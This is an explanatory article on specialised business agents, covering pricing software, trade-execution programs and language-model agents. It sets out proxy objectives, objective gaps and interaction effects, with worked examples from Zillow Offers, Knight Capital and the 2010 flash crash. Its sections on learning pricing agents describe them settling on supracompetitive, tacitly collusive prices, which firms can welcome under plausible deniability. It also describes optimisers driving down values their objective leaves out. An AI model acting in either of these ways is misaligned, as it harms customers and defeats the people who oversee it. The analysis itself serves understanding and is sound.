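# Specialised AI agents in firms and behaviour their designers did not intend

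## What specialised business agents are and how they are built

A specialised agent is software that carries out one business task by repeatedly observing, deciding and acting, without a person approving each action. Brokers use them to work through large share orders, shops use them to change prices, and some developers have tried letting a language model run a small business day to day. Hotels and airlines have run revenue-management programs for decades, since before the current interest in artificial intelligence (AI). *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) traces the wider spread of pricing software to the growth of online marketplaces.

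Each of these agents has an objective, the quantity or instruction that its designers build, train or tell it to pursue. The objective is usually a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the firm wants. For example, an agent may pursue this week's profit when the firm wants a business that will still have customers in five years. Most problems with these agents come from a mismatch between the proxy and what the firm wants, though some come from bugs and some appear only when several agents interact in one market.

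### The loop

The agent takes in data and turns them into an estimate it needs, or into a short description of its current situation, which engineers call a state. It then carries out the action that looks best for its objective and receives new data as feedback, and the loop repeats. Pricing software follows this pattern closely. The OECD's *Algorithmic pricing and competition in G7 jurisdictions* (2025), a briefing for the competition authorities of seven large economies, describes programs that forecast demand from prices, sales volumes, stock and customers' responsiveness. The programs then compare how different prices would probably affect revenue, profit or market share, and apply the best one in near real time.

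If a pension fund tried to sell 500,000 shares in a single order, it would push the price down before the sale was complete, so its broker's execution program splits the sale into small orders across the day. The program uses quotes and recent trades to estimate how much the market will trade in the next few minutes. A common objective is to match the volume-weighted average price, which is the day's average price with larger trades counting for more. Each action is a sell order for perhaps 400 shares. The feedback is a report of how many sold and at what price, which the program uses to check whether it is ahead of or behind schedule. The program does not consider whether the fund should be selling the shares.

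A shop's repricing tool can be simpler still. It reads rivals' prices for the same item, and its state may be just the lowest one. Its instruction might be to charge a cent less than that price but never less than $8. Its action is to set a new price, and its feedback is whatever rivals charge next, so it doesn't need to look at its own sales.

For a reinforcement learner that sets prices, the state might be the prices that all sellers charged last time, the action a price from a fixed list, and the feedback the profit that followed. That profit changes how the program will choose when the same state recurs, whereas the repricing tool keeps following the same rule.

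A language-model agent is a large language model that acts through tools to pursue an objective, which is written as a sentence or a page of instructions. It receives information as text, such as supplier emails, a bank balance or a stock list. Its state is the text currently in front of it plus any notes it has saved. It can send an email, place an order or change a price, and it gets feedback as more text. Vending-Bench tests models this way in a simulated vending-machine business. "Specialised" refers to the agent's job rather than its software, since the same model could also draft a contract.

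### Three ways of building one

The oldest method is to write the rules by hand. A pricing manager decides what should happen in each case (undercut by a cent, stop at $8, go back up to $12 when the rival sells out), and a programmer puts it into code. Anyone can read the rules in the code, but the reasons for them usually aren't written down. None of these rules refers to profit, so the tool will keep undercutting even on a day when that loses money.

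A second method is to estimate demand and then optimise the price. *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (Wu and Zeevi, 2026) describes a standard version for a seller that does not know its demand curve. The program fits a straight line to its past prices and sales, computes the price that would maximise revenue if the line were right, and charges that price plus a small random amount. It varies the price because a seller that always charges the same price learns nothing about sales at other prices. Suppose the fitted line puts daily sales at 100 − 10*p*, where *p* is the price. Revenue is *p*(100 − 10*p*), which peaks at *p* = 5, so the program charges roughly 5 today and refits the line tomorrow. For a general line *a* + *bp*, with *b* negative, the best price is −*a*/(2*b*).

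Here the designer's intent enters through the quantity to maximise and, less visibly, through the demand model. The line above leaves out rivals' prices. If a rival happens to raise its price when the program does, sales hold up, and the program overestimates its customers' tolerance for high prices. Wu and Zeevi simulated two sellers who ignored each other's prices and cut back their random price tests over time. From identical settings, one run ended near the competitive price, another near the price that two colluding sellers would choose, and a third somewhere between. No designer had chosen any of these outcomes. Ignoring rivals does not reliably lead to high prices, though. In their model, continued heavy testing brings prices back to the competitive level, and a seller that tracks its rivals earns more than one that does not.

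The third method is to learn from reward. A reinforcement-learning program starts without a model of customers or rivals. It tries actions, records the rewards, and gradually favours actions that have produced high rewards in similar situations. In Q-learning, the type economists have studied most, the program keeps a table with one entry for each combination of situation and action. Each entry is a running estimate of the reward from taking that action in that situation, including later rewards. Calvano and colleagues gave each of two sellers 15 possible prices and a memory of one round, which makes 15 × 15 = 225 situations and 3,375 entries. After each round, the program adjusts a single entry towards what it has just observed. It chooses prices at random at first, then increasingly often chooses the price with the highest entry.

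Because later rewards count, a price that earns less now can still have the highest entry if it tends to lead to better situations later. The program can therefore learn a strategy that nobody wrote. The designer chooses the reward, the permitted actions, the information in the state, the amount of random experimentation and the weight on future rewards, then has to watch the trained program to find out what it does. The method is also slow. The programs of Calvano and colleagues needed hundreds of thousands of rounds, more than most shops could run with experimental prices on real customers.

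Language-model agents do not fit neatly under any of the three. One company trains the model for general use, partly by reward, and another later gives it a goal in ordinary language. The agent's behaviour reflects the intentions of both companies, but the firm that deploys it controls only the goal it added.

### How many firms use them

Official statistics mostly measure the use of AI in general, so they are a poor guide to the use of specialised agents. They count an office where somebody drafts letters with a chatbot but can leave out a shop whose hand-written rule changes a thousand prices a night. Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) found that the share of firms with ten or more staff using at least one AI technology rose from about 12 percent in September 2023 to about 35 percent in June 2026, though only a tenth of those users called their use extensive. The survey excludes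 finance and insurance, according to a freedom-of-information reply from the ONS (2026), so it does not cover the banks and insurers that run trading programs. The levels are lower in the EU and the United States. Eurostat's figure for EU firms of the same size was 20 percent in 2025, according to The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*, and Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms* gives 17 to 20 percent for American businesses between December 2025 and May 2026.

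*AI Adoption Research* (2026), a survey from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), asked specifically about "agentic" AI. It is based on interviews with 3,500 firms between February and May 2025. Sixteen percent of the firms used AI, and 7 percent of those used agentic AI, or about one firm in a hundred overall. Among the AI users, 84 percent reported at least some human input or checking and 2 percent reported none. The interviews are more than a year old, and the share of firms with agents is probably higher now.

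Researchers have had to rely on indirect evidence of how widely firms use AI to set prices. Avaradi, Liu and Zhao (2026), in *AI-Powered Algorithmic Pricing and Monetary Policy*, counted American job advertisements and found that the share of pricing jobs asking for AI skills grew from 0.12 percent in 2010 to 3 percent in 2025. An employer that advertises such a job may not use AI to set its own prices. In a related count by Adams, Liu and Miller (2026), Deloitte, a consultancy, posted the most such jobs, and it may well be hiring for its clients' projects.

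Simple methods are still common where researchers can identify the software. Werner's *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Calzolari and Hanspach of repricing tools offered to sellers on sites such as Amazon. In that study, 27 percent of the tools were described as self-learning, while 44 percent of providers used simpler methods such as fixed rules. These figures rely on the vendors' own descriptions and count products rather than the shops that use them. In 2024 findings reported by the OECD, the Italian competition authority concluded that airline pricing on routes to Sicily and Sardinia still depended mostly on rules and human control. Friberg's *Pricing Algorithms* uses records of which algorithm each Swedish petrol station used between 2021 and 2023, and only a handful used AI. An older survey by the Norwegian Competition Authority (2021), which covered hand-written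 and learned pricing together, found that 20 percent of responding firms used pricing algorithms and 55 percent monitored by algorithm or other automated means.

### Competitive price, monopoly price and the profit-gain index

Economists judge whether pricing agents charge too much by comparing their prices with two benchmarks. The competitive price, also called the Nash price, is the price at which no firm gains by changing its own price alone. The monopoly price maximises the firms' joint profit. Any price above the competitive price is called supracompetitive, whatever its cause.

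Werner uses a market small enough to work through by hand. Two sellers offer the same good, which costs them nothing to supply. Sixty buyers want one unit each, will pay up to 4, and go to the cheapest seller; at equal prices the sellers split them. Prices are whole numbers. If both sellers charge 4, each earns 30 × 4 = 120, and no other common price earns them more. But either could drop to 3, take all sixty buyers and make 180. When both charge 1, each earns 30 and the temptation is gone: a price of 0 earns nothing, and a price of 2 loses every customer. So 1 is the competitive price. (With two sellers, 2 also just passes the test, because undercutting it brings in the same 60. Werner takes 1 as the benchmark since it also holds with three sellers.)

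The profit-gain index, which Calvano and colleagues write as Δ, places actual profit on a scale between these two outcomes:

$$\Delta = \frac{\text{profit} - \text{Nash profit}}{\text{monopoly profit} - \text{Nash profit}}$$

If both of Werner's sellers charge 3, each earns 90, and the index is (90 − 30)/(120 − 30), or about 0.67. If both charge 2, the index is 0.33.

Firms can sell well above cost even at a score of zero. In the main market of Calvano and colleagues, whose sellers offer slightly different products, the competitive price is already about 47 percent above cost, and the monopoly price is roughly twice as far above it. A small positive score may come only from rounding. The programs in that study choose from a list of prices that need not include the exact competitive one, and rounding up to the next price on the list can by itself produce a score of about 0.12. A high score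 does not show whether profits stay high because each seller would answer a price cut with cuts of its own, or because the programs have failed to discover that a cut would raise their profits.

### Three kinds of unintended behaviour

An implementation fault occurs when a system does not meet its specification. For example, in 2012 a botched software update at the American broker Knight Capital caused a program to send a large number of unintended orders.

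In an objective gap, by contrast, the software works as instructed, but the instruction left out something that the firm or society values. For example, a repricing tool set to undercut the cheapest rival, with no minimum price, will follow a rival's typing error down to a few cents and sell the whole stock at that price.

An interaction effect is an outcome that several agents produce together and that none of their designers specified. Suppose one seller's rule is to charge 1 percent less than its rival, and the rival's rule is to charge 25 percent more than the first seller. Each round multiplies both prices by 0.99 × 1.25, or about 1.24, so after ten rounds they have risen more than eightfold. Both rules run as written, and either would be harmless against a rival with a steady price. Learning programs can produce subtler interaction effects. In experiments by Calvano and colleagues,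 each program set prices to maximise only its own profit and exchanged no messages with the others, yet prices still settled above the competitive level.

The distinction matters for catching the problem early. Checking a program against its specification can reveal an implementation fault, but it will miss an objective gap, because the specification itself is wrong. An interaction effect may not show up when agents are tested individually.

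Behaviour is unintended if no designer specified it or aimed at it. Much unintended behaviour can still be foreseen. For example, a designer who had asked what happens when a rival mistypes a price would have given the repricing tool a minimum price. With learning agents, people can often foresee the type of outcome but not the details. Since Calvano and colleagues published their work, a firm that deploys a profit-maximising learner has had reason to know that prices may settle above the competitive level, even if it cannot predict the exact price.

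A firm may also welcome unintended behaviour, such as supracompetitive pricing that profits sellers at their customers' expense. In tacit collusion, prices stay high without any agreement because rivals would punish a cut. Wu and Zeevi remark that this is attractive to sellers when it comes from harmless-looking software, because the program's opacity gives them plausible deniability. A firm that buys a pricing program because it expects this result has intended it, even if the code never refers to rivals. Outsiders may be unable to tell that firm from one that bought the same program in good faith.

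## How firms set the objective and what it leaves out

Firms usually give an agent a narrow target because they can measure it. A shop knows by Monday what it sold last week and at what profit, and it can compare both with the prices it charged. It knows much less about how many customers have decided not to come back. Slow feedback matters most for agents that learn from reward. A Q-learning program rewarded for repeat business over the following year would receive its first reward only after a year. Targets also tend to follow the way a firm divides responsibility. If the head of pricing is responsible for revenue, the pricing software will probably be given revenue as its target too, and complaints about high prices will go to customer service, whose data the software doesn't use.

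### Two targets and a missing cost

Suppose a shop sells *q* = 100 − *p* units a day at price *p*, and each unit costs it 40. Its daily profit is (*p* − 40)(100 − *p*). An agent that maximises profit charges 70, sells 30 units and earns 900. An agent that maximises revenue, *p*(100 − *p*), charges 50 and sells 50 units. Revenue rises from 2,100 to 2,500, but profit drops to 500.

The revenue target does not include the unit cost. If the supplier raised that cost to 60, the agent would still charge 50 and lose 10 on every unit, or 500 a day, while meeting its target. The same could happen with a language-model agent whose instructions cover only revenue.

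Profit is a proxy as well. Suppose that for every 1 the shop charges above 50, it loses 30 in later business because some regular customers switch to another shop. The shop's accounts show the second column of this table but not the third or fourth.

| Price | Measured profit | Later business lost | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| 55 | 675 | 150 | 525 |
| 60 | 800 | 300 | 500 |
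| 65 | 875 | 450 | 425 |
| 70 | 900 | 600 | 300 |

The best price is now 55. Raising the price from 50 to 55 is a real improvement, but each further step up to 70 also looks like one, and 70 would come out best in a week-long price test. The revenue target, which had looked clearly worse, now does better than the profit target (500 against 300), but only because its error happens to be in the opposite direction.

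### Workers with several duties

Economists studied this problem in the design of pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, considered a worker with several duties, only some of which the employer can measure. One of their examples is paying teachers by their students' test scores, which critics feared would lead teachers to drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. Similarly, a factory worker paid per unit may produce more units of lower quality, or wear out the machine.

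In their model the worker chooses a list of efforts *t*, at a personal cost *C*(*t*), which bring the employer a benefit *B*(*t*). The employer sees only noisy measures of those efforts, *x* = *μ*(*t*) + *ε*, and pays a wage *α*ᵀ*x* + *β*, where *α* holds one weight for each measure. The employer looks for the weights that maximise

$$B(t) - C(t) - \tfrac{1}{2}\, r\, \alpha^{T}\Sigma\,\alpha$$

given that the worker will choose whatever *t* maximises *α*ᵀ*μ*(*t*) − *C*(*t*). Here *r* is the worker's dislike of risk and Σ describes the size of the measurement errors, so the last term is the cost of making someone's pay depend partly on luck.

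For most of their results, Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that the burden on a worker depends only on the total attention they give to the job. Rewarding a measured duty more heavily then draws attention away from the unmeasured ones, so the reward for the measurable part of a job should be weaker when the rest is harder to measure. In some cases the best contract is a fixed wage.

Software is not risk-averse, but Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that the problem can arise without risk aversion if the employer cannot observe the benefit well enough to reward it directly. A bigger difference from human employees is that a pricing program does not neglect customers for lack of attention. In the shop, the conflict arises because the same price determines both current margin and future goodwill.

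A fixed wage has no useful counterpart for a program either. A teacher on a fixed salary still teaches, but if every weight in a program's objective is zero, all prices score the same and the program has no basis for choosing one.

Their other remedies carry over better. They find that when performance is hard to measure, an employer can restrict what the worker may do instead of adjusting the rewards. The shop could set a maximum price of 60, which would raise true value from 300 to 500 without anyone measuring goodwill. They also recommend giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. A pension fund divides work in a similar way when its managers decide what to sell and its broker's execution program times the orders. Dividing the tasks would not help the shop, because nobody can separate a price's effect on margin from its effect on goodwill.

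### When more optimisation lowers true value

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) asked when optimising an incomplete objective stops helping and starts doing harm. In their model, a person values *L* attributes of the world, and the person's utility *U* rises with each of them. The agent's objective is a proxy that counts only *J* of these attributes, where *J* < *L*. Resources are limited by a constraint *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 on the state of the world *s*, so beyond some point more of one attribute requires less of another. The agent keeps changing the world to raise the proxy until it can go no higher.

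Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a service that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The best mix is 5 of each, for a total of 20. Suppose the designers put only revenue and engagement into the objective, because the other two are harder to measure. If no attribute can fall below zero, the agent ends with about 7.1 of each counted attribute and none of the others, for a total of about 14.1. In their simulation, utility rose at first, levelled off and then fell quickly. It ended below its starting level whichever two attributes went into the objective.

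If the process settles, every attribute outside the proxy provably ends at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the agent could lower it a little more and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy includes. This may be tolerable if the lowest possible value is not very low.

Their main theorem gives the conditions under which it is not tolerable. For every level of utility *u*, the set of states that are both feasible and at least that good,

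$$\{\,s : C(s) \le 0 \ \text{and}\ U(s) \ge u\,\},$$

must be compact, which loosely means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. At least one uncounted attribute must also be able to fall far enough. Under these conditions, optimising any fixed proxy that leaves something out will eventually bring utility below *u*, whichever attributes the designer picked and whichever algorithm the agent runs. The compactness condition tends to hold when each attribute has diminishing returns, as most things a business cares about probably do.

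Other assumptions fit a pricing or trading agent less well. The theorem assumes the agent can trade any attribute against any other, but a pricing agent controls only prices. In the table above, the pricing agent stops at 70, where measured profit peaks, and the shop is still worth something. An agent that also orders stock, picks suppliers and answers customers has more ways to sacrifice what its objective leaves out. The theorem also covers only optimisers, so it does not apply to a hand-written undercutting rule, which can go wrong without maximising anything.

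The size of the possible loss also varies. A customer can leave only once, so the shop's loss of goodwill is limited. A trading program that uses borrowed money can lose more than the firm owns.

The assumption that matters most in practice is that the objective never changes, since firms do revise their targets. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that revision can work if, at each review, the person resets the proxy to the attributes that currently add the most utility per unit of resource. Each step then raises true utility, provided the agent wastes nothing and moves in small enough steps. The agent must not change the world faster than the person can react. A shop that reviews its prices every week could perhaps keep up, but a trading program may send thousands of orders between checks. The reviewer must also be able to see what the firm is losing, and the shop in the table sees only rising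 profit.

As a second remedy, they consider making the agent leave everything outside its objective unchanged. This removes the problem in theory, but the designer would need to know what "everything" includes. Another approach is to limit how hard the agent optimises, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's work among several papers that discuss it. The shop would gain from such a limit, provided somebody stopped the agent near 55.

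### The objective as an incomplete contract

A designer who cannot measure goodwill might still try to write down what the agent should do about it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare an agent's objective to a contract that does not specify the right behaviour in every circumstance. *Learning from Learning Machines* (2020) describes the ideal that would, which economists call a complete contingent contract. Real contracts fall short because people make mistakes, courts cannot enforce some terms, and thinking through every case takes too much effort. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell see the same causes in software, where designers make mistakes, some things are hard to measure, and engineering time is expensive.

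Incomplete contracts between people still mostly work. If a manager tells a sales clerk to match the lowest price in town, and a rival mistakenly advertises a television for 5 cents, the clerk will ask before selling one at that price. The clerk understands the purpose of the instruction and the consequences they would face for following it literally. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose research into AI that could fill gaps in a similar way, by drawing on the norms and laws that surround a contract.

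Anything missing from a repricing tool's rules or a Q-learning program's reward has no effect on what the software does. Language-model agents are a partial exception because they were trained on a great deal of writing about how shopkeepers behave, but a firm can't assume they will apply what they learned.

### Targets chosen with rivals in mind

In the examples so far, a firm loses money when its agent pursues something other than profit. When only a few firms compete, however, an owner can gain by giving the agent a different goal, which economists call strategic delegation. *Organizational design* (2010) traces the idea to Schelling's 1960 work and names Vickers (1985) among the papers that founded the field. Another founding paper is Fershtman and Judd's *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (1987), which shows that when managers know one another's incentives, owners who care only about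 profit will almost never tell their managers to maximise it.

Suppose two firms make the same product at a cost of 40 per unit, each chooses how much to make, and the price is 100 minus their total output. If both maximise profit, each makes 20 units, the price is 60 and each earns 400. Now one owner tells its agent to count the unit cost as 25. That agent makes 30 units, its rival does best by cutting back to 15, and the price falls to 55. At the true cost of 40, the first owner earns 15 per unit, or 450 in total, and the rival earns 225.

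But the rival's owner can do the same. When each owner gives the best instruction in response to the other's, each agent counts the cost as 28 and makes 24 units, and each firm earns only 288. Both owners would have earned more if neither had distorted the target, although their customers would have paid higher prices.

When firms compete by setting prices, as shops do, the distortion goes the other way. Suppose the two products differ slightly, and each firm sells 100 minus twice its own price plus its rival's price. The cost is still 40. If both firms pursue profit, each charges 60 and earns 800. An owner can gain by instructing its agent to treat the cost as higher than 40, because the agent then charges more, which encourages the rival to raise its price too. If both owners do this, with no agreement between the firms, each agent follows its instructions and treats the cost as about 43.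 Prices rise to about 62 and each firm earns about 833. At the monopoly price of 70, each would earn 900, so the profit-gain index is about 0.33.

A target that departs from profit is therefore not always a mistake, but this argument holds only if rivals know the target and believe it will last. A manager's pay contract is hard to change quickly, while a firm can alter a number in its software overnight without telling anyone. However, a rival that records prices for months may be able to work out how the software responds. The theory shows how firms could gain from choosing software settings this way, but it is not evidence that they do.

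The same market shows why a firm may leave unplanned behaviour alone. Suppose two learning programs drift from a price of 60 to the monopoly price of 70. Each seller earns 100 more per day, and its customers lose 350: they pay 10 more on each of 30 units, and they go without 10 units that were worth a total of 50 more to them than those units cost at the old price. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield say an agent's objective should also reflect the values of the other people it affects, but the firm writes the objective.

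Better measurement would help with lost goodwill, because the shop eventually bears that loss itself. It would not help when the losses fall on customers, because a seller that knew them exactly would still earn more by doing nothing. Landlords whose pricing software raises rents may be in a similar position. Someone outside such a firm would have to give it a reason to change.

### Zillow Offers

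Zillow, an American property website, began buying houses directly from their owners in April 2018. The business, called Zillow Offers, repaired the houses and resold them. In November 2021 Zillow Group (2021) announced that it would close the business and cut about a quarter of its staff. It wrote down the value of its houses by about $304 million, because it had paid more for them in the third quarter than it now expected to get back. It expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mostly on houses it had not yet bought.

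Much of the public detail about what went wrong comes from a lawsuit in which shareholders accuse Zillow of misleading them. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington set out their allegations in *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc.* (2022) and let most of the case go ahead. At that stage the court had to treat the allegations as true, so its account is not a finding of fact.

Zillow blamed forecast error. Its offers started from the Zestimate, an automated estimate of a house's current value. According to the court, a pricing expert adjusted this figure, and other models estimated how long the house would take to sell and how its value would change in the meantime. From February 2021, Zillow made initial offers in some markets without the expert. Fortune (2021) reported that Rich Barton, the chief executive, told investors the home-buying business depended on accurately forecasting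 prices three to six months ahead. He blamed the closure on how unpredictable those prices had proved. In a forecast error of this sort, the software estimates the right quantity but gets it wrong, which is different from having a bug or a badly chosen target.

In the spring of 2021, though, Zillow's models seem to have made the opposite error. Former employees told the shareholders' lawyers that the models were underestimating how fast prices were rising, so Zillow was buying too few houses.

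Barton had set a goal for Zillow of buying and selling 5,000 houses a month, and the shareholders say executives were focused on reaching it by 2024. Jeremy Wacksman, the chief operating officer, told an investment conference that Zillow aimed to keep its margin per house within 2 percent of zero. In the second quarter of 2021 the margin was 5.76 percent. Zillow was earning more per house and buying fewer houses than it had planned, and higher offers would appear to fix both.

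A firm can count the houses it bought this week, but it has to wait months to learn what they were worth. Holmstrom and Milgrom analysed a closely related problem, in which an employer cannot measure changes in an asset's value, and concluded that in that case the employer should give only weak rewards for output.

A volume target also makes forecast errors more expensive. Suppose half of a firm's offers are 5 percent too high and half are 5 percent too low. Owners know their own houses, so they will mostly accept the high offers. The firm then overpays for the houses it gets, even though its forecasts are right on average. The more houses it has to buy, the less selective it can be.

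The third element was human intervention in pricing. The shareholders allege that managers started a programme called Project Ketchup, which added "overlays" to the prices set by the algorithm and the pricing analysts. The 2022 order describes average increases of 4 to 8 percent between about June and August 2021. A 2024 order, which Zillow Group (2026) reproduced in its petition to the Supreme Court, gives a maximum of 7 percent and states that purchases more than doubled in a single quarter. Zillow argued on appeal that it had not revealed its manual overlays until later in November 2021, so it does not seem to dispute that they existed. On a $400,000 house, a 6 percent overlay adds $24,000, three times the $8,000 that Wacksman's margin allowed.

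The company's figures give a rough idea of how much the overlays mattered. Zillow bought 9,680 houses in the third quarter and sold 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). The write-down was about $31,000 per house bought, or roughly 8 percent of the average price of the houses it sold, which was about $387,000. Overlays of 4 to 8 percent could therefore account for between half and nearly all of the write-down. This estimate is crude because the houses Zillow bought may have differed in price from those it sold, and the overlays may not have applied to every purchase. Still, it suggests that forecast error does not fully explain the write-down.

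The shareholders also say that Zillow tried to recover the money by paying contractors less for renovations, that contractors began to refuse the work, and that unsold houses piled up. Zillow blamed low sales on limited capacity for renovation and resale when it reported its results, which gives some support to the last point. Each delay meant the company held houses for longer than planned, in a market it was already struggling to predict.

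Zillow Offers is therefore a poor example of software pursuing a bad target. If the shareholders are right, people pursued the volume target by overruling the software. The court case may show how large the overlays were and why managers added them. On 5 October 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear Zillow's appeal, according to the Washington Legal Foundation, which had filed a brief urging it to take the case. Law360 reports that the trial is due in September 2027.

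## Trading programs that carry out a narrow instruction at speed

Zillow's managers had months to change course, but in 2012 the broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million from 45 minutes of trading, while its engineers were still looking for the software bug responsible. Two years earlier, a program selling futures for a mutual-fund company had worked exactly as specified during a crash in which the American stock index fell more than 5 percent in under five minutes.

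### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. One of its systems, a router called SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, set out what went wrong in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

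If a customer wants 500 shares and a router buys 100 at a time, a counter has to track the purchases and stop the router at 500. Power Peg, an old function in Knight's router, had such a counter. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code and did not retest Power Peg. After that change, if anyone switched Power Peg on again, it would keep sending orders no matter how many shares it had already bought.

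This did no harm for seven years. Then Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange scheme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August 2012. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no marker on each order) that had once switched Power Peg on. A server with the new code sent orders marked "yes" to the new scheme, but a server without it started Power Peg instead. Knight installed the code in stages from 27 July, and a technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.

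At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system at Knight began emailing a group of staff about a router error labelled "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these messages before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

When trading began, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth sent order after order for each one it received. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but that information never reached the router. The 212 customer orders led to over 4 million executions (completed trades) in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. The router averaged about 19,000 trades per customer order, or nearly 1,500 a second.

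When the market opened, senior staff noticed a large position building up in an account for trades that Knight's systems could not match to an order. The account had a $2 million limit, but no software enforced it. The monitoring tool did not display limits or raise alarms, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Because the account collected trades from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where the growing position came from.

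The engineers searched for the fault while the router went on trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, a natural first step when new software seems to misbehave. This exposed the old code on those servers too, so more incoming orders started Power Peg.

By the time Knight stopped the router, it had bought about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 stocks and sold short about $3.15 billion in 74 others. The loss was roughly 7 percent of those positions combined. The router's own trades probably caused some of the loss by moving prices. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10 percent while Knight accounted for over half the trading.

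The SEC concluded that a simple second check of the installation could have caught the missed server. A control comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it would have helped against many other bugs. Knight already had reason to consider such controls, because in October 2011 one of its desks had traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that desk's system without asking whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. It later paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) called its first case under the market access rule.

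### The sell program of 6 May 2010

The E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Investors who own shares can sell E-minis as a hedge, because if the market falls, the gain on the futures offsets the loss on the shares. At 2:32 p.m. on 6 May 2010, a mutual-fund company began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, as a hedge.

The staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, reconstructed the day in *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*. The market was already nervous about Greek government debt. By 2:30 the buy orders waiting in the E-mini market had shrunk from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion. The fund company used a program that aimed to sell 9 percent of the volume traded over the previous minute, "without regard to price or time". With *t* counting minutes,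 the rule was roughly

$$\text{sales}(t) = 0.09 \times \text{volume}(t-1)$$

The company had made a sale at least as large within the previous year. For that sale it combined manual trading with several programs that took account of price and time as well as volume, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. On 6 May the same number took 20 minutes. The blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010) excerpts a New York Times article that named the company as Waddell & Reed. Barclays Capital had supplied the algorithm, but Waddell & Reed chose the settings.

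The rule uses volume as a proxy for how much selling the market can absorb. This is usually sensible, since a busy market tends to have more buyers, but it fails when the volume comes from traders passing the same contracts back and forth.

### How reselling speeds up the selling

Suppose other investors trade 20,000 contracts a minute among themselves, and fast trading programs resell each contract they get from the fund company *k* times within the same minute. Volume is then

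$$\text{volume}(t) = 20{,}000 + (1+k)\times\text{sales}(t)$$

The table shows the fund company's sales in each minute, starting from an ordinary minute with a volume of 20,000.

| Minute | No reselling | Resold 5 times | Resold 12 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,800 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| 2 | 1,962 | 2,772 | 3,906 |
| 3 | 1,977 | 3,297 | 6,370 |
| 4 | 1,978 | 3,580 | 9,253 |

Without reselling, the pace hardly changes. With five resales per contract, it levels off at about 3,900 contracts a minute, almost double the pace without reselling. With twelve, it never levels off, because each contract sold adds 13 to the volume, and 9 percent of 13 is more than one further contract. The threshold is a little over ten resales. Above it, the selling accelerates until the order is complete, even though outside investors are trading no more than before.

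High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds, traded nearly 140,000 contracts between 2:41 and 2:44 while cutting their holdings by about 2,000. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, they traded over 27,000 contracts and added only about 200 to their holdings. The regulators' staffs called this rapid reselling a "hot potato" effect and found that the sell program responded to the extra volume by selling faster.

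By their figures, the program sold about 35,000 contracts in the first 13 minutes, or 2,700 a minute, and the other 40,000 in roughly the next six, or 6,700 a minute. So feedback did speed up the selling, but it was far from runaway. Most of the acceleration came after prices had started to recover, so it is harder to blame for the fall.

### What ended the fall

The E-mini fell about 3 percent between 2:41 and 2:44, and another 1.7 percent in the 15 seconds before 2:45:28. By then, waiting buy orders had fallen to less than 1 percent of their morning level. Durkin, chief operating officer of the E-mini market's operator, CME Group, said in *Flash Crash Conference* (2011) that in the last moments the price dropped 12.75 points in about half a second, including the final 6 points in 5 milliseconds. Stop orders for about 400 contracts caused that 6-point drop. A stop order is a standing instruction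 to sell once the price falls to a set level, and each such sale can push the price down to the level that triggers the next.

CME's software detects chains of this kind, and it paused trading for five seconds. Traders could enter and cancel orders during the pause, but no trades could take place. The market reopened slightly higher and rose more than 40 points in three minutes. The sell program kept selling until about 2:51, but this did not hold the price down once buyers had returned.

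Individual shares took longer to recover. Some traders had been buying cheap E-minis and selling shares against them, which spread the fall to the stock market. Many firms' trading systems then paused automatically because prices had moved so sharply, and staff had to decide whether it was safe to restart. The pauses protected each firm, but the stock market stayed open, so sellers found few buyers left. CME, by contrast, had stopped all trading in the E-mini at once. Some orders met only stub quotes, placeholder prices that market makers post far from the real price to satisfy a duty to quote, and shares traded for a penny or for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled over 20,000 trades at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 levels.

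### How much the sell program mattered

CME Group (2010) disputed the weight the regulators' staffs gave the sell program. It pointed out that the 75,000 contracts were 1.3 percent of the day's volume, that the fund company sold more than half of them while prices were rising, and that the company made less than 5 percent of all sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the decline.

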